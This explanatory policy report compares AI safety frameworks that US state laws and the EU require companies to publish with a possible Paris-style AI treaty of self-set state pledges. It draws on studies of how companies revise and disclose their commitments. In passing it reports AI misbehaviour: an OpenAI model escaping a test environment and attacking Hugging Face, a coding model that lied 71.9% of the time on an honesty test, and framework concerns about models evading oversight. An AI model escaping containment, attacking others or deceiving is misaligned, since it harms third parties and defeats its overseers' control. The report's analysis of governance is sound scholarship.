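# Differences between AI companies' mandated safety frameworks and states' self-set treaty pledges

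## What the laws require of companies and what a treaty would ask of states

A frontier AI framework is a document in which an AI developer states how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. The largest developers first wrote these frameworks voluntarily. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require them to publish a framework and follow it, and the European Union has reached a similar result through a code of practice attached to its AI Act. A framework written under such a law is a mandated framework, though the developer still decides most of its content.

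Governments have meanwhile looked for an international agreement on AI safety that enough states would accept. One suggestion is to borrow from the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. Under that agreement, each country makes a self-set pledge, meaning that it chooses its own target, and must regularly report on that target to the others.

Mandated frameworks and self-set pledges both let the parties choose what they promise but bind them to publish it, report on it and update it. This hybrid design lies between voluntary and prescriptive schemes. Under a purely voluntary scheme, such as the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments that leading AI companies signed in May 2024, parties choose their promises and nobody can compel them to report. Under a prescriptive scheme, the rule-maker also sets what the parties must do. California's legislature tried this with SB 1047, whose requirements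 included the ability to shut a model down entirely, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

For companies, the case for the hybrid design rests mostly on the limits of what regulators can know. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute study of the three state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can track. For states, the case rests on consent, since a state that dislikes a treaty's content can stay out. Politics blurs this contrast somewhat. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Center for Strategic and International Studies comparison of nine frontier AI schemes, found that the most demanding state bills failed while those close to existing industry practice became law. Even so, California did not need any developer's consent to pass its law.

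### SB 53 and its relatives

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, was the first of the American statutes to take effect, on 1 January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law in the online archive AGORA, defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must have a framework.

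Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the document. It has to describe its approach to ten subjects. They include:

- the capability thresholds at which it judges that a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the mitigations it applies on the strength of those assessments;
- the security of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that anyone stealing the model would need to copy;
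- the risks from using its models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The developer decides how close to such an outcome it may go and what it will do as it gets closer.

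Two companies can therefore comply with SB 53 while making very different promises. Suppose one writes that it will halt work on any model that gives expert-level help with a biological weapon until outside specialists have approved its safeguards. Another might write that it will take such a capability into account when deciding whether to release the model. SB 53 holds each company to its own commitment, which requires much less of the second company.

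The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This rule does not prevent a developer from weakening its framework.

Besides the framework, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results with each new frontier model. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets. Frontier developers of any size must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A large developer that breaches its duties faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California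 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The state's Attorney General brings the case. Private parties cannot sue over noncompliance, although employees can sue over retaliation for whistleblowing.

New York has a similar law, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the state amended it in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). CSIS notes that the act sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours, and lacks the whistleblower protections that most comparable schemes contain.

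Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Its computing and revenue thresholds match California's. According to the National Law Review, the law takes effect in two stages. From 1 January 2027, developers must file annual statements disclosing their identity and ownership, and may not make material misrepresentations. From 1 January 2028, they must also publish a framework, issue transparency reports and report incidents. They must also undergo an annual audit by an independent third party from that date, which neither California nor New York requires. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A federal law may pass before the 2028 duties begin. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would set a single national standard and also require an annual review of each framework.

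In the EU, the binding duties are in the AI Act, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way of meeting them. A developer may decline to sign the Code and show compliance by other means. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. The EU presumes "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, as Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) note in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals. That is a tenth of the American threshold, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. CSIS adds that the European list of risks extends to large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Signatories send the full framework to the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only if publication would help to assess or reduce the risk.

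The hybrid design varies somewhat across the laws that apply to companies. SB 53 is the clearest example of the design, because the public can read a company's commitments and the law requires the company to keep them.

### The Paris Agreement as the model for states

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their emissions by negotiated amounts. Many of them missed their targets, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris what future AI summits must learn from climate change* presents this history as a lesson for AI diplomacy. The Paris Agreement replaced negotiated targets with pledges that each country chose for itself, and more than 190 parties joined.

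Three articles of the treaty do the work that SB 53 does for companies.

Article 4 of the Paris Agreement requires each party to prepare, communicate and maintain a "nationally determined contribution", the treaty's term for a self-set climate pledge, and to submit a new one every five years. Each new contribution is supposed to go further than the last and to reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". A party must also pursue domestic measures aimed at achieving its contribution.

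Article 13 requires parties to report their emissions and the information others need to track their progress, in practice every two years. Technical experts review the reports, and each party then takes part in a session where other governments can question it. The process must be non-intrusive, non-punitive and respectful of national sovereignty.

Article 15 creates a committee of experts to promote compliance, again without punishment. Under rules the parties adopted in 2018, the committee takes up a case on its own initiative when a party fails to submit a contribution or a mandatory report. It does not examine the content of what a party has filed. At most, it can recommend an action plan and issue findings of fact.

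A party does not break the treaty merely by missing its target. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* describes the remaining pressure as political, in that governments expect one another to raise their pledges and any that fall behind risk their reputations.

SB 53 requires a developer to comply with the framework it wrote, whereas the Paris Agreement requires a state only to aim at its target. States are also expected to make each new pledge under Paris stronger than the last, an expectation SB 53 does not place on developers. Evidence that companies keep their published promises is evidence about a duty to comply, which a treaty that copied the Paris rules would not contain. Evidence about whether companies publish on time or explain their changes applies more readily to treaties, because both regimes impose duties of that sort.

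### Who has proposed such a treaty for AI

No AI treaty built on self-set pledges exists, and as of late November 2026 no government appears to have formally proposed one. The idea has come from commentators.

Ana Palacio, a former foreign minister of Spain, makes the most direct case for a Paris-style agreement on AI in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, a 2026 column written for Project Syndicate and published in Pearls and Irritations. She values the climate treaty for its voluntary commitments, regular updates and broad participation. She also thinks that states that distrust each other need testing, limits and verification, which she takes from nuclear non-proliferation. Her agreement would set common thresholds for closer scrutiny, require incident reports and let political bodies impose consequences on those who ignore their commitments. It would be much stricter than the Paris Agreement,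 and states would lose much of their choice over what they commit to.

The Harvard International Review essay, last updated in February 2025, is more doubtful. It credits self-chosen targets with getting countries to join, but also reports the common complaint that they allow weak pledges and free-riding. It suggests that China and the United States may be less willing to restrain themselves on AI than on climate because each fears giving the other an advantage. It also reports that most experts who draw the comparison would prefer a scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change to a treaty.

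Most detailed proposals for AI treaties are prescriptive. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed those published since 2023 and found that most would regulate every model above a common limit on training computation, with suggested limits ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for example, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the scale of training and verify the cap by tracking AI chips, on the grounds that the parties do not trust each other. Under such a plan, states would make no pledges of their own beyond agreeing to join.

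Framework conventions leave more room because states accept broad obligations first and settle the specifics later in protocols. The Paris Agreement grew out of one, the UN climate convention. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, recommend the same approach for AI. The first binding treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention of 2024, has some hybrid features. Each party declares how it will address the risks from private companies' AI and must report periodically to the others. But parties choose only how to honour shared principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and do not set their own pledges on catastrophic risk.

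Governments have so far preferred declarations. In February 2026, 86 states, including the United States and China, signed a summit text on "safe" AI whose initiatives are all voluntary, according to UNN's *86 countries signed a declaration on "safe" artificial intelligence*. The Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026, also called the Paris Call, is more specific. Its first signatories were nine states, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and share information on serious incidents. The declaration does not call for individual pledges from states, and it sets no timetable for national reports. Neither the United States nor China had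 signed when BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* appeared. Two weeks later, President Emmanuel Macron put the total at 18 heads of state and government, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

Macron was addressing a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, that did not seek a treaty. At the same summit, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risk management "within the next year", with independent oversight, as Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* reports. His request is the nearest thing to an official opening for self-set pledges. In Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, explains that the framework should help each country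 build its own mechanisms for assessing and managing risk, which would leave the content largely to states. It is unclear whether states would also accept a binding duty to publish and report, and without one the result would be another voluntary scheme. All 193 UN members are due to discuss AI again in New York in May 2027, at the second session of a dialogue that Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* describes.

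### The inference from companies to states

Under a minimal AI treaty on the hybrid design, each state would write down how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from advanced AI under its jurisdiction. It would publish this pledge, report on it at fixed intervals, revise it on a schedule and let others review the reports. One state might promise to license every training run above a size it picks, while another might promise only to test the models its own agencies use.

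Nobody has observed states under such a treaty. Companies, however, already live under laws with a similar structure, and it is tempting to reason from them:

1. Companies with a legal duty to publish and update safety frameworks that they write themselves behave in certain ways.
2. States with a treaty duty to publish and update safety pledges that they write themselves would resemble those companies in the respects that explain this behaviour.
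3. Therefore states under such a treaty would behave in similar ways.

This is an argument from analogy, so true premises would make the conclusion likely but not certain. Premise 1 can be checked against the record, and it could be true of one kind of behaviour and false of another. Premise 2 is harder to establish, although it only requires states to resemble companies in whatever produces the behaviour in question. A state that nobody can fine is a poor match if companies publish to avoid a regulator's fines, but the match may be quite good if they publish because silence would look bad next to their rivals' documents.

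Six differences threaten premise 2:

- Enforcer. California's Attorney General can take a developer to court without its consent. A state answers to an outside body only so far as it has agreed to.
- False statements. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the framework, while a government that misreports to its treaty partners seldom pays a penalty.
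- Auditors. Illinois will make developers admit an independent auditor every year; states can refuse inspectors, or decide what they see.
- Liability and investors. A company that misdescribes its safety practices may have to answer to injured customers and to shareholders. A state has no shareholders, and sovereign immunity shields it from many lawsuits.
- Security exemptions. A developer may redact its published framework to protect national security, but it must describe and justify the redaction as far as the security concern allows. A government can keep a whole programme out of its pledge and is usually the judge of its own reasons.
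- State ownership. A state may own or operate the very systems that its pledge covers, in which case the body that should supervise the developer and the developer itself are parts of one government.

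## What the record on companies shows

SB 53 has applied for less than a year, so there is little direct evidence of how companies behave under such a law. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a February review of the science by more than 100 experts, that it was too early to assess in detail how the new laws affect companies' practice. Most of the evidence concerns frameworks that companies first wrote voluntarily, some of which now have legal force.

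That evidence supports four findings, some much better than others.

### Voluntary promises before the laws

In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored each company's public conduct against them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six highest scorers, all with at least 60%, were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. The scores depend on what companies have disclosed, so a low scorer may have done more than the public can see. The study also found that the commitments were often too vague to establish what would satisfy them, and that nobody had set up a way to monitor them or inform the public.

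The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 were easier to check, because signatories promised to publish a framework for severe risks before the Paris summit of February 2025. Sixteen developers signed at Seoul (ITU, *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, 2025), and others joined later (UK government, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how these frameworks change, found published frameworks from twelve developers. At least four signatories, including Samsung, therefore have none.

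The deadline seems to have mattered. The earliest frameworks that Zhu collected from Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all date from the eight days up to 10 February 2025. Cohere followed a day later and NVIDIA a week after that. Nobody could have fined these companies for being late, so the date and the prospect of comparison with rivals probably did much to make them publish.

xAI published the first version of its safety framework on time, but it was a draft made up largely of placeholders, according to Gallagher's essay *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, from the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies. xAI published a more complete version in August 2025, six months late.

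### Finding 1: publication duties produce documents

SB 53 set a legal deadline of 1 January 2026 for publishing safety frameworks. According to Zhu, Anthropic published a document for the statute on 19 December 2025 and xAI did so on 30 December. Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already had frameworks. By September 2026, every major developer of frontier models published one, according to Zhu.

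It is hard to say how much of this the law caused. Most of these companies had published before California legislated, so SB 53 added fewer new documents than the total. The evidence supports the more modest finding that large developers publish something when they face a deadline and an audience that will notice if they don't.

The law has had a clearer effect on which document a company treats as its legal one. Anthropic had published a Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, setting out what it would do if a model reached particular capability levels. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and kept the older policy as a voluntary document. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as significantly thinner, with risk tiers that have no binding mitigations attached.

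In May 2026, OpenAI similarly published a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) says the new document explains how the company's practices "align with emerging legal requirements" in California and the EU. xAI instead replaced its voluntary framework with the one it wrote for the statute.

Gallagher's explanation is that Anthropic was minimising its commitments. It had an incentive to, since each specific promise in the legal document is another one the state can punish a developer for breaking. Another, more innocent possibility is that both companies wanted a text arranged around what several regulators ask for. Their new documents both cover harmful manipulation, which the European rules address and California's do not.

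The two kinds of document are not completely separate either. Zhu found that Anthropic removed its plans for security audits from its voluntary policy in February 2026, and that they reappeared in more general terms in its compliance framework. Anthropic never told readers of the voluntary policy about the connection.

### Finding 2: developers decide how demanding their frameworks are

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains that California left the content of safety frameworks to developers because they hold much of the relevant expertise. Scholars call this approach management-based regulation, and governments used it for food safety and toxic chemicals long before AI.

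The resulting frameworks share a structure but have little else in common. Bengio and colleagues call them the most detailed form of voluntary risk management in use, but find that they vary substantially in scope, thresholds and enforceability. In a foreword to their report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that the world's risk management frameworks are still immature, "with limited quantitative benchmarks".

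Numbers matter here because an outsider can check them. Some developers that once gave numbers have since removed them, as Zhu's comparison of successive versions shows:

- Google DeepMind set one threshold at AI substantially accelerating AI development, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as its example. The next version refers only to "historical rates".
- xAI made deployment conditional on a model lying less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. In June 2026 it replaced the figure with a general statement that it applies acceptance criteria to each risk.
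- Anthropic required a comprehensive assessment once a model's "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better methods, had grown fourfold. It dropped that trigger in February 2026 in favour of a risk report every three to six months, which is at least also easy to check.

A legal minimum can also lead a company to weaken a stronger commitment. Microsoft used to promise to discuss every six months how its framework might need to improve. In February 2026 it changed the interval to at least every twelve months, citing "regulatory obligations" in its changelog. SB 53 and the EU Code both require a yearly review. This is only one case, but a treaty that sets a minimum reporting frequency could have the same effect on a state that already reports more often.

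Outsiders have little way to judge whether companies do even what they chose to put in their frameworks. Bengio and colleagues report a lack of evidence on how far developers meet their voluntary commitments and what stops them from meeting the rest. They add that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor for emerging risks. Illinois's audits, which begin in 2028, should supply some of that information.

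People who accept this finding still disagree about whether it is a fault. The policy analyst Dean Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that SB 53 may be stronger because it prescribes so little. Gallagher replies that companies left to write their own rules will converge on the weakest ones. The record shows no such convergence so far. The frameworks still differ widely, although they have moved in a common direction, as the next finding describes.

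### Finding 3: revisions tend to weaken commitments, and companies disclose them poorly

Most assessments score a framework on a single date, so they cannot show whether a company has strengthened or weakened it. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version he could retrieve of the twelve developers' frameworks, along with any explanations the companies had published for their revisions. Only seven developers had issued more than one labelled version, which gave nineteen pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of those pairs in detail, covering 710 instances of a commitment.

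The procedure had four steps:

1. List every commitment in the earlier version, whatever its strength, from "must" down to "may".
2. Find its counterpart in the later version and record whether the company kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated it. Record new commitments separately.
3. Decide whether the change is material, meaning that it alters the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose or what consequence follows.
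4. Read the company's own account of the revision and ask whether someone who read nothing else would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Of these, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened if it became stricter in one respect and looser in another, but excluding these mixed cases only lowers the share to 70%. The share stays between 67% and 78% whichever developer is excluded.

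The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If these count as changes too, weakened, removed and relocated commitments make up just under half of the total. Companies added promises while loosening existing ones. Meta added 57 in its 2026 revision, which raised its total even though it openly relaxed a central rule. Zhu's method counts a new promise to hold meetings the same as an abandoned promise to halt training, so it does not establish whether the additions outweigh the losses.

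To measure disclosure, Zhu set aside the four xAI pairs because xAI had published no account of its revisions. That left 392 material changes across eight pairs. The strict standard required the company to make clear both what changed and in which direction. Under the lenient standard, the company only had to point to the changed commitment or to a specific group of commitments that included it. The table gives the share of changes that failed each standard.

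| Type of change | Number | Not identified, strict standard | Not identified, lenient standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or relocated | 187 | 70% | 33% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 52% | 30% |
| New commitment | 151 | 62% | 27% |
| All | 392 | 64% | 30% |

On the strict standard, companies were noticeably worse at disclosing weakened commitments than strengthened ones. On the lenient standard, the difference nearly disappeared. That is, companies usually said which part of the framework had changed, but were less likely to make clear that they had weakened it.

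Some of the undisclosed changes were substantial. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework promised to keep enabling external research and government access for model releases. The second version makes outside evaluation discretionary, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this. In 2024 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause or delay when its safeguards fell behind and committed instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no account of the change. Meta also weakened a rule but disclosed it, stating in its 2026 changelog that its response to a high-risk model had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

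Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version number, two of them with material changes. Meta made one of those changes in March 2025, narrowing the range of models its whole framework covered.

#### How far to trust the numbers

Claude models did much of the coding, and their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. Zhu wrote the rules, reviewed disputed cases and made the final decisions, and no second person coded independently. Two other Claude models checked a sample of fifty items. Their answers closely matched Zhu's on which changes were material and on the direction of those changes. Agreement on whether the company had announced a change was about 0.6, where 1 is perfect. This is below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

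Some of the three headline figures are therefore more reliable than others. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of changes that weaken commitments fell from 77% to 75%. The strict disclosure figure fell from 67% to 64%, though counting by section of the document rather than by individual commitment lowers it to 49%. The lenient figure fell from 53% to 30%, so it depends heavily on how a coder reads a vague changelog.

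The eight pairs come from only six companies and omit some of the best disclosure. For five other revisions, Anthropic published a redline, a marked-up copy showing every edit. Zhu traced one of these revisions and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the written summaries left out two. There is no comparable figure for other industries, so nobody can say whether 64% is unusually high.

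SB 53 has not visibly improved matters. The strict figure was 60% for the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% for the five completed afterwards, though these are far too few to show the law's effect. One reason to expect little change is that the justification the law requires can explain why a framework changed without listing what changed. The EU Code calls for a changelog describing how and why the framework changed, but a general summary can satisfy that too. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each changed commitment and the direction of the change. The same rule would be easy to apply to a treaty, because no one would have to judge whether a state's new pledge is good enough.

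xAI's June 2026 revision is a harder case. Zhu found 44 material changes and no published account of any of them, but xAI owed the public a justification only if the revision was a "material modification", a term that SB 53 does not define.

#### Why commitments weaken

People inside the companies give competition as the explanation. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Crossing a threshold would have obliged Anthropic to slow down while its rivals carried on. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led the company to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, said the company could not keep unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

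The frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic support this account, since each makes the company's restraint depend partly on what its rivals do. OpenAI now allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. Google DeepMind may consider how much risk its model adds beyond competitors' models when making decisions about deployment. Anthropic's current policy commits it to delay dangerous development when it has a significant lead, and only for as long as it believes the lead lasts.

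Competition explains the weakening better than it explains the poor disclosure. To explain the disclosure, Zhu draws on organisational research. One theory is that specialisation keeps any single part of an organisation from seeing the whole, so whoever writes the changelog describes the themes they had in mind and misses individual changes. That would make disclosure patchy, but it doesn't explain why weakened commitments would be disclosed less well than other changes. A second theory could explain this: organisations display formal rules to outsiders while separating those rules from what they actually do. Zhu does not infer intent, since changelog writers may just be keener to talk about their new measures. The evidence for the second theory is also fairly weak, because the difference in disclosure appears only on the strict standard.

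Some weakening may also be sensible. Developers wrote the early frameworks before they had much experience of testing for these dangers, and a threshold that sounded reasonable in 2023 may have proved unworkable. Zhu's coding covers the direction of each change but not whether the change was justified.

### Finding 4: outsiders can compare what a company promised with what it did

The first public test under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, describes this as the first launch the company treated as "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework requires safeguards for such models against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had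 broken SB 53 by releasing the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI disputed this, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The company said that the safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that this model had not shown such autonomy. It also conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

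An outside critic could thus find the relevant promise and the company's own rating of the model, and argue that the two did not match. The argument could not be settled from the public documents, because it depended on what OpenAI had meant by its rule and how autonomous the model was.

The second major allegation came in September and concerned the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI had published in May. Under the framework, OpenAI gives each new model a risk level from one to three in each of four categories (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control). The levels determine which protections the company must apply. The Midas Project said OpenAI had published no such levels for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian report based on Fortune's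 coverage.

OpenAI again said it complied with the law. It had evaluated the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it described as the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. The newer document explained how OpenAI's practices matched legal requirements. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that the company rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level, under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project responded that this framework has no separate assessment for loss of control, so readers could not tell whether Astra had the protections its risk level required.

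OpenAI may have assigned levels without publishing them. The gap still shows how keeping two frameworks makes outside checking harder, since a company can answer a question about one document by pointing to its work under the other.

Comparison was easier where a company had committed to a number. Gallagher reports that a week after xAI adopted its 50% limit on MASK in August 2025, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Nobody disputes the figure or the limit, so readers can judge that excuse. This happened before SB 53 took effect, which suggests that a specific, published promise is enough for outsiders to make the comparison, even when no law requires the company to keep it.

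Outsiders also depend on companies to reveal what they have done. In February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode for Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. The company first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model covered the update, and later said it had carried out additional ones. Gallagher suspects the update ran on a new, unannounced model, but only Google could confirm this.

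Outsiders can see even less of the models that a company uses only internally. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to meet the framework's definition of Critical cyber capability, which would have required stronger safeguards before development could continue. He could make that comparison only because the incident had become public.

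SB 53 was supposed to add consequences to this kind of scrutiny. After the February allegation, the California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state sued OpenAI in November over the attack on Hugging Face, but the claims described in the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) are based on a law against unfair and fraudulent business practices.

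## When a finding about companies can be applied to states

Companies publish safety frameworks when they face a deadline, and they usually weaken their commitments when they revise them. Whether states would do the same under a treaty depends on why companies do it. A finding about companies applies to states if the same causes operate among states, or if different causes there have the same effect.

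Most differences between companies and states have nothing to do with the behaviour in question, so counting them doesn't help decide whether a finding about companies applies to states. For example, only states have armies, but an army has no obvious effect on whether a report arrives on time.

### The domestic analogy

People have argued from life inside a state to relations between states for centuries. Scholars of international relations call this argument the domestic analogy. Hedley Bull, one of its best-known critics, described it as the inference that states must need a common power above them because individuals need one in order to live in peace. Suganami (1985), in *Domestic analogy in proposals for world order, 1814-1945*, reconstructs a version from James Lorimer, a nineteenth-century law professor in Edinburgh:

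1. Experience shows that individuals need a government with legislative, judicial and executive branches if they are to live together in an orderly way.
2. States are like individuals.
3. Therefore states need an international government with the same three branches.

Most objections concern step 2. Thomas Hobbes thought that people without a government would live in misery, and he used kings, with their forts and spies, as an example of life without one. But he added that kings protect their subjects' livelihoods by staying armed and watchful, so the same misery does not follow.

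Bull developed this into four reasons why states can bear anarchy better than individuals. A state can give its citizens a civilised life even while it has rivals abroad. It lacks some of the vulnerabilities of a human body. Great powers are much safer from attack than small ones, whereas even the weakest person has a fair chance of killing the strongest. States are also more economically self-sufficient than individuals.

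Suganami objects that Bull switches between asking how people fare under anarchy and how states fare, as though these were one question. A word like "vulnerability" means different things for a person and for a state, so it is doubtful that the two can be compared. The word "reputation" raises the same problem when findings about AI developers are applied to states. A developer with a poor safety reputation may lose customers and recruits, while a government may lose the trust of its allies. Both care about their reputations, but not necessarily for the same reason.

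The analogy has also had defenders, including Hersch Lauterpacht, who became a judge at the International Court of Justice. He regarded international law as an incomplete legal system that could still grow into a full one. Traditional international law accepted treaties that one state had forced on another, though no domestic court would uphold a contract made that way. Lauterpacht called this a "missing link" and thought the League of Nations had begun to restore it. If he was right, some differences between companies and states are temporary. For example, states have no external auditor for their AI pledges today, but a treaty could create one.

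*The domestic analogy and world order proposals* (Suganami, 1989) finds that many writers used the domestic analogy without wanting a world government. This "legal school" would leave states sovereign but give them international courts and legislatures. A "diplomatic school" prefers practices that states developed among themselves, such as diplomacy. A treaty on the hybrid design takes less from domestic law than the legal school would, since it copies the duties to publish and report but has no counterpart to California's Attorney General.

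Companies resemble states more than individuals do. Like states, they are organisations with many departments and vary enormously in size and power, which weakens some of Bull's objections. The main objection, that companies are subject to a government and states are not, still applies.

Some claims about states need no analogy. Suganami gives the example of C.A.W. Manning, who argued in 1935 that the collective security system of his day could work only if enough states were disposed to tolerate it. Manning thought he was using the domestic analogy, but Suganami points out that the claim follows by deduction because it is necessarily true of any social system. It is also true of both states and companies that outsiders can check a promise against conduct only if they can find out about both. How often outsiders find out is an empirical question, and the causes matter again in answering it.

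### Law for states and law administered by states

*Law for States* (Goldsmith and Levinson, 2009) argues that nobody can enforce a constitution against a government, which is also a common objection to treaties. The US Supreme Court may rule against the President, but it is part of the government and has no money or troops to compel obedience. James Madison, one of the Constitution's main designers, called written rights "parchment barriers" because majorities had repeatedly broken through them. He put more faith in officials who would defend their own powers against one another.

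Goldsmith and Levinson conclude that the usual division between domestic and international law obscures a more important one, between law for states and law administered by states. Constitutions and treaties are both law for states, because they govern an actor with no higher authority. Ordinary domestic law is administered by states, which can use their courts and police to make people and companies obey. SB 53 is ordinary domestic law, whereas an AI treaty would be law for states.

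Constitutional law may therefore be a better comparison for a treaty than company regulation is. Nobody can force a government to obey constitutional law or a treaty, and scholars of constitutional and international law have arrived at similar explanations of why governments follow them.

One answer is that governments often had no wish to do what the rule forbids. If that explains most compliance, states under an AI treaty would mainly pledge what they already do, and a high rate of kept pledges would be weak evidence that the treaty changed their behavior. Another answer is reciprocity, where a party in power may leave its opponents' speech alone because it expects the same treatment when it loses office. Reciprocity would make reporting valuable even without penalties, since a state can return another's restraint only if it can observe that restraint. A third possibility is that rules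 gradually change what officials think is right.

Goldsmith and Levinson also give examples of compliance and evasion. Popular presidents leave office at the end of their second term, yet prayer continued in some public schools despite the Supreme Court's decisions against it, even though school boards do answer to higher authorities. Visibility probably explains some of the difference, because everyone would notice a president who refused to leave, while few people see what happens in a particular classroom. Similarly, a broken pledge to publish a document by a certain date would be easy to notice, while a broken pledge about how a government laboratory tests its models would be harder to notice.

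Goldsmith and Levinson anticipate the most serious objection to the comparison with constitutions, which is that states' interests differ more than those of groups within a country, making rules harder to sustain without an enforcer. They make no claim about whether constitutions or treaties work better. Reciprocity may also be weaker between states, because political parties take turns in office while the United States does not expect to swap places with China.

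A review in Jotwell, an online journal about recent legal scholarship, objects that game theory can explain why states comply with international law but cannot settle the law's normative status. The objection matters less for predicting behaviour, though a government may comply with a treaty partly because it believes the treaty binds it.

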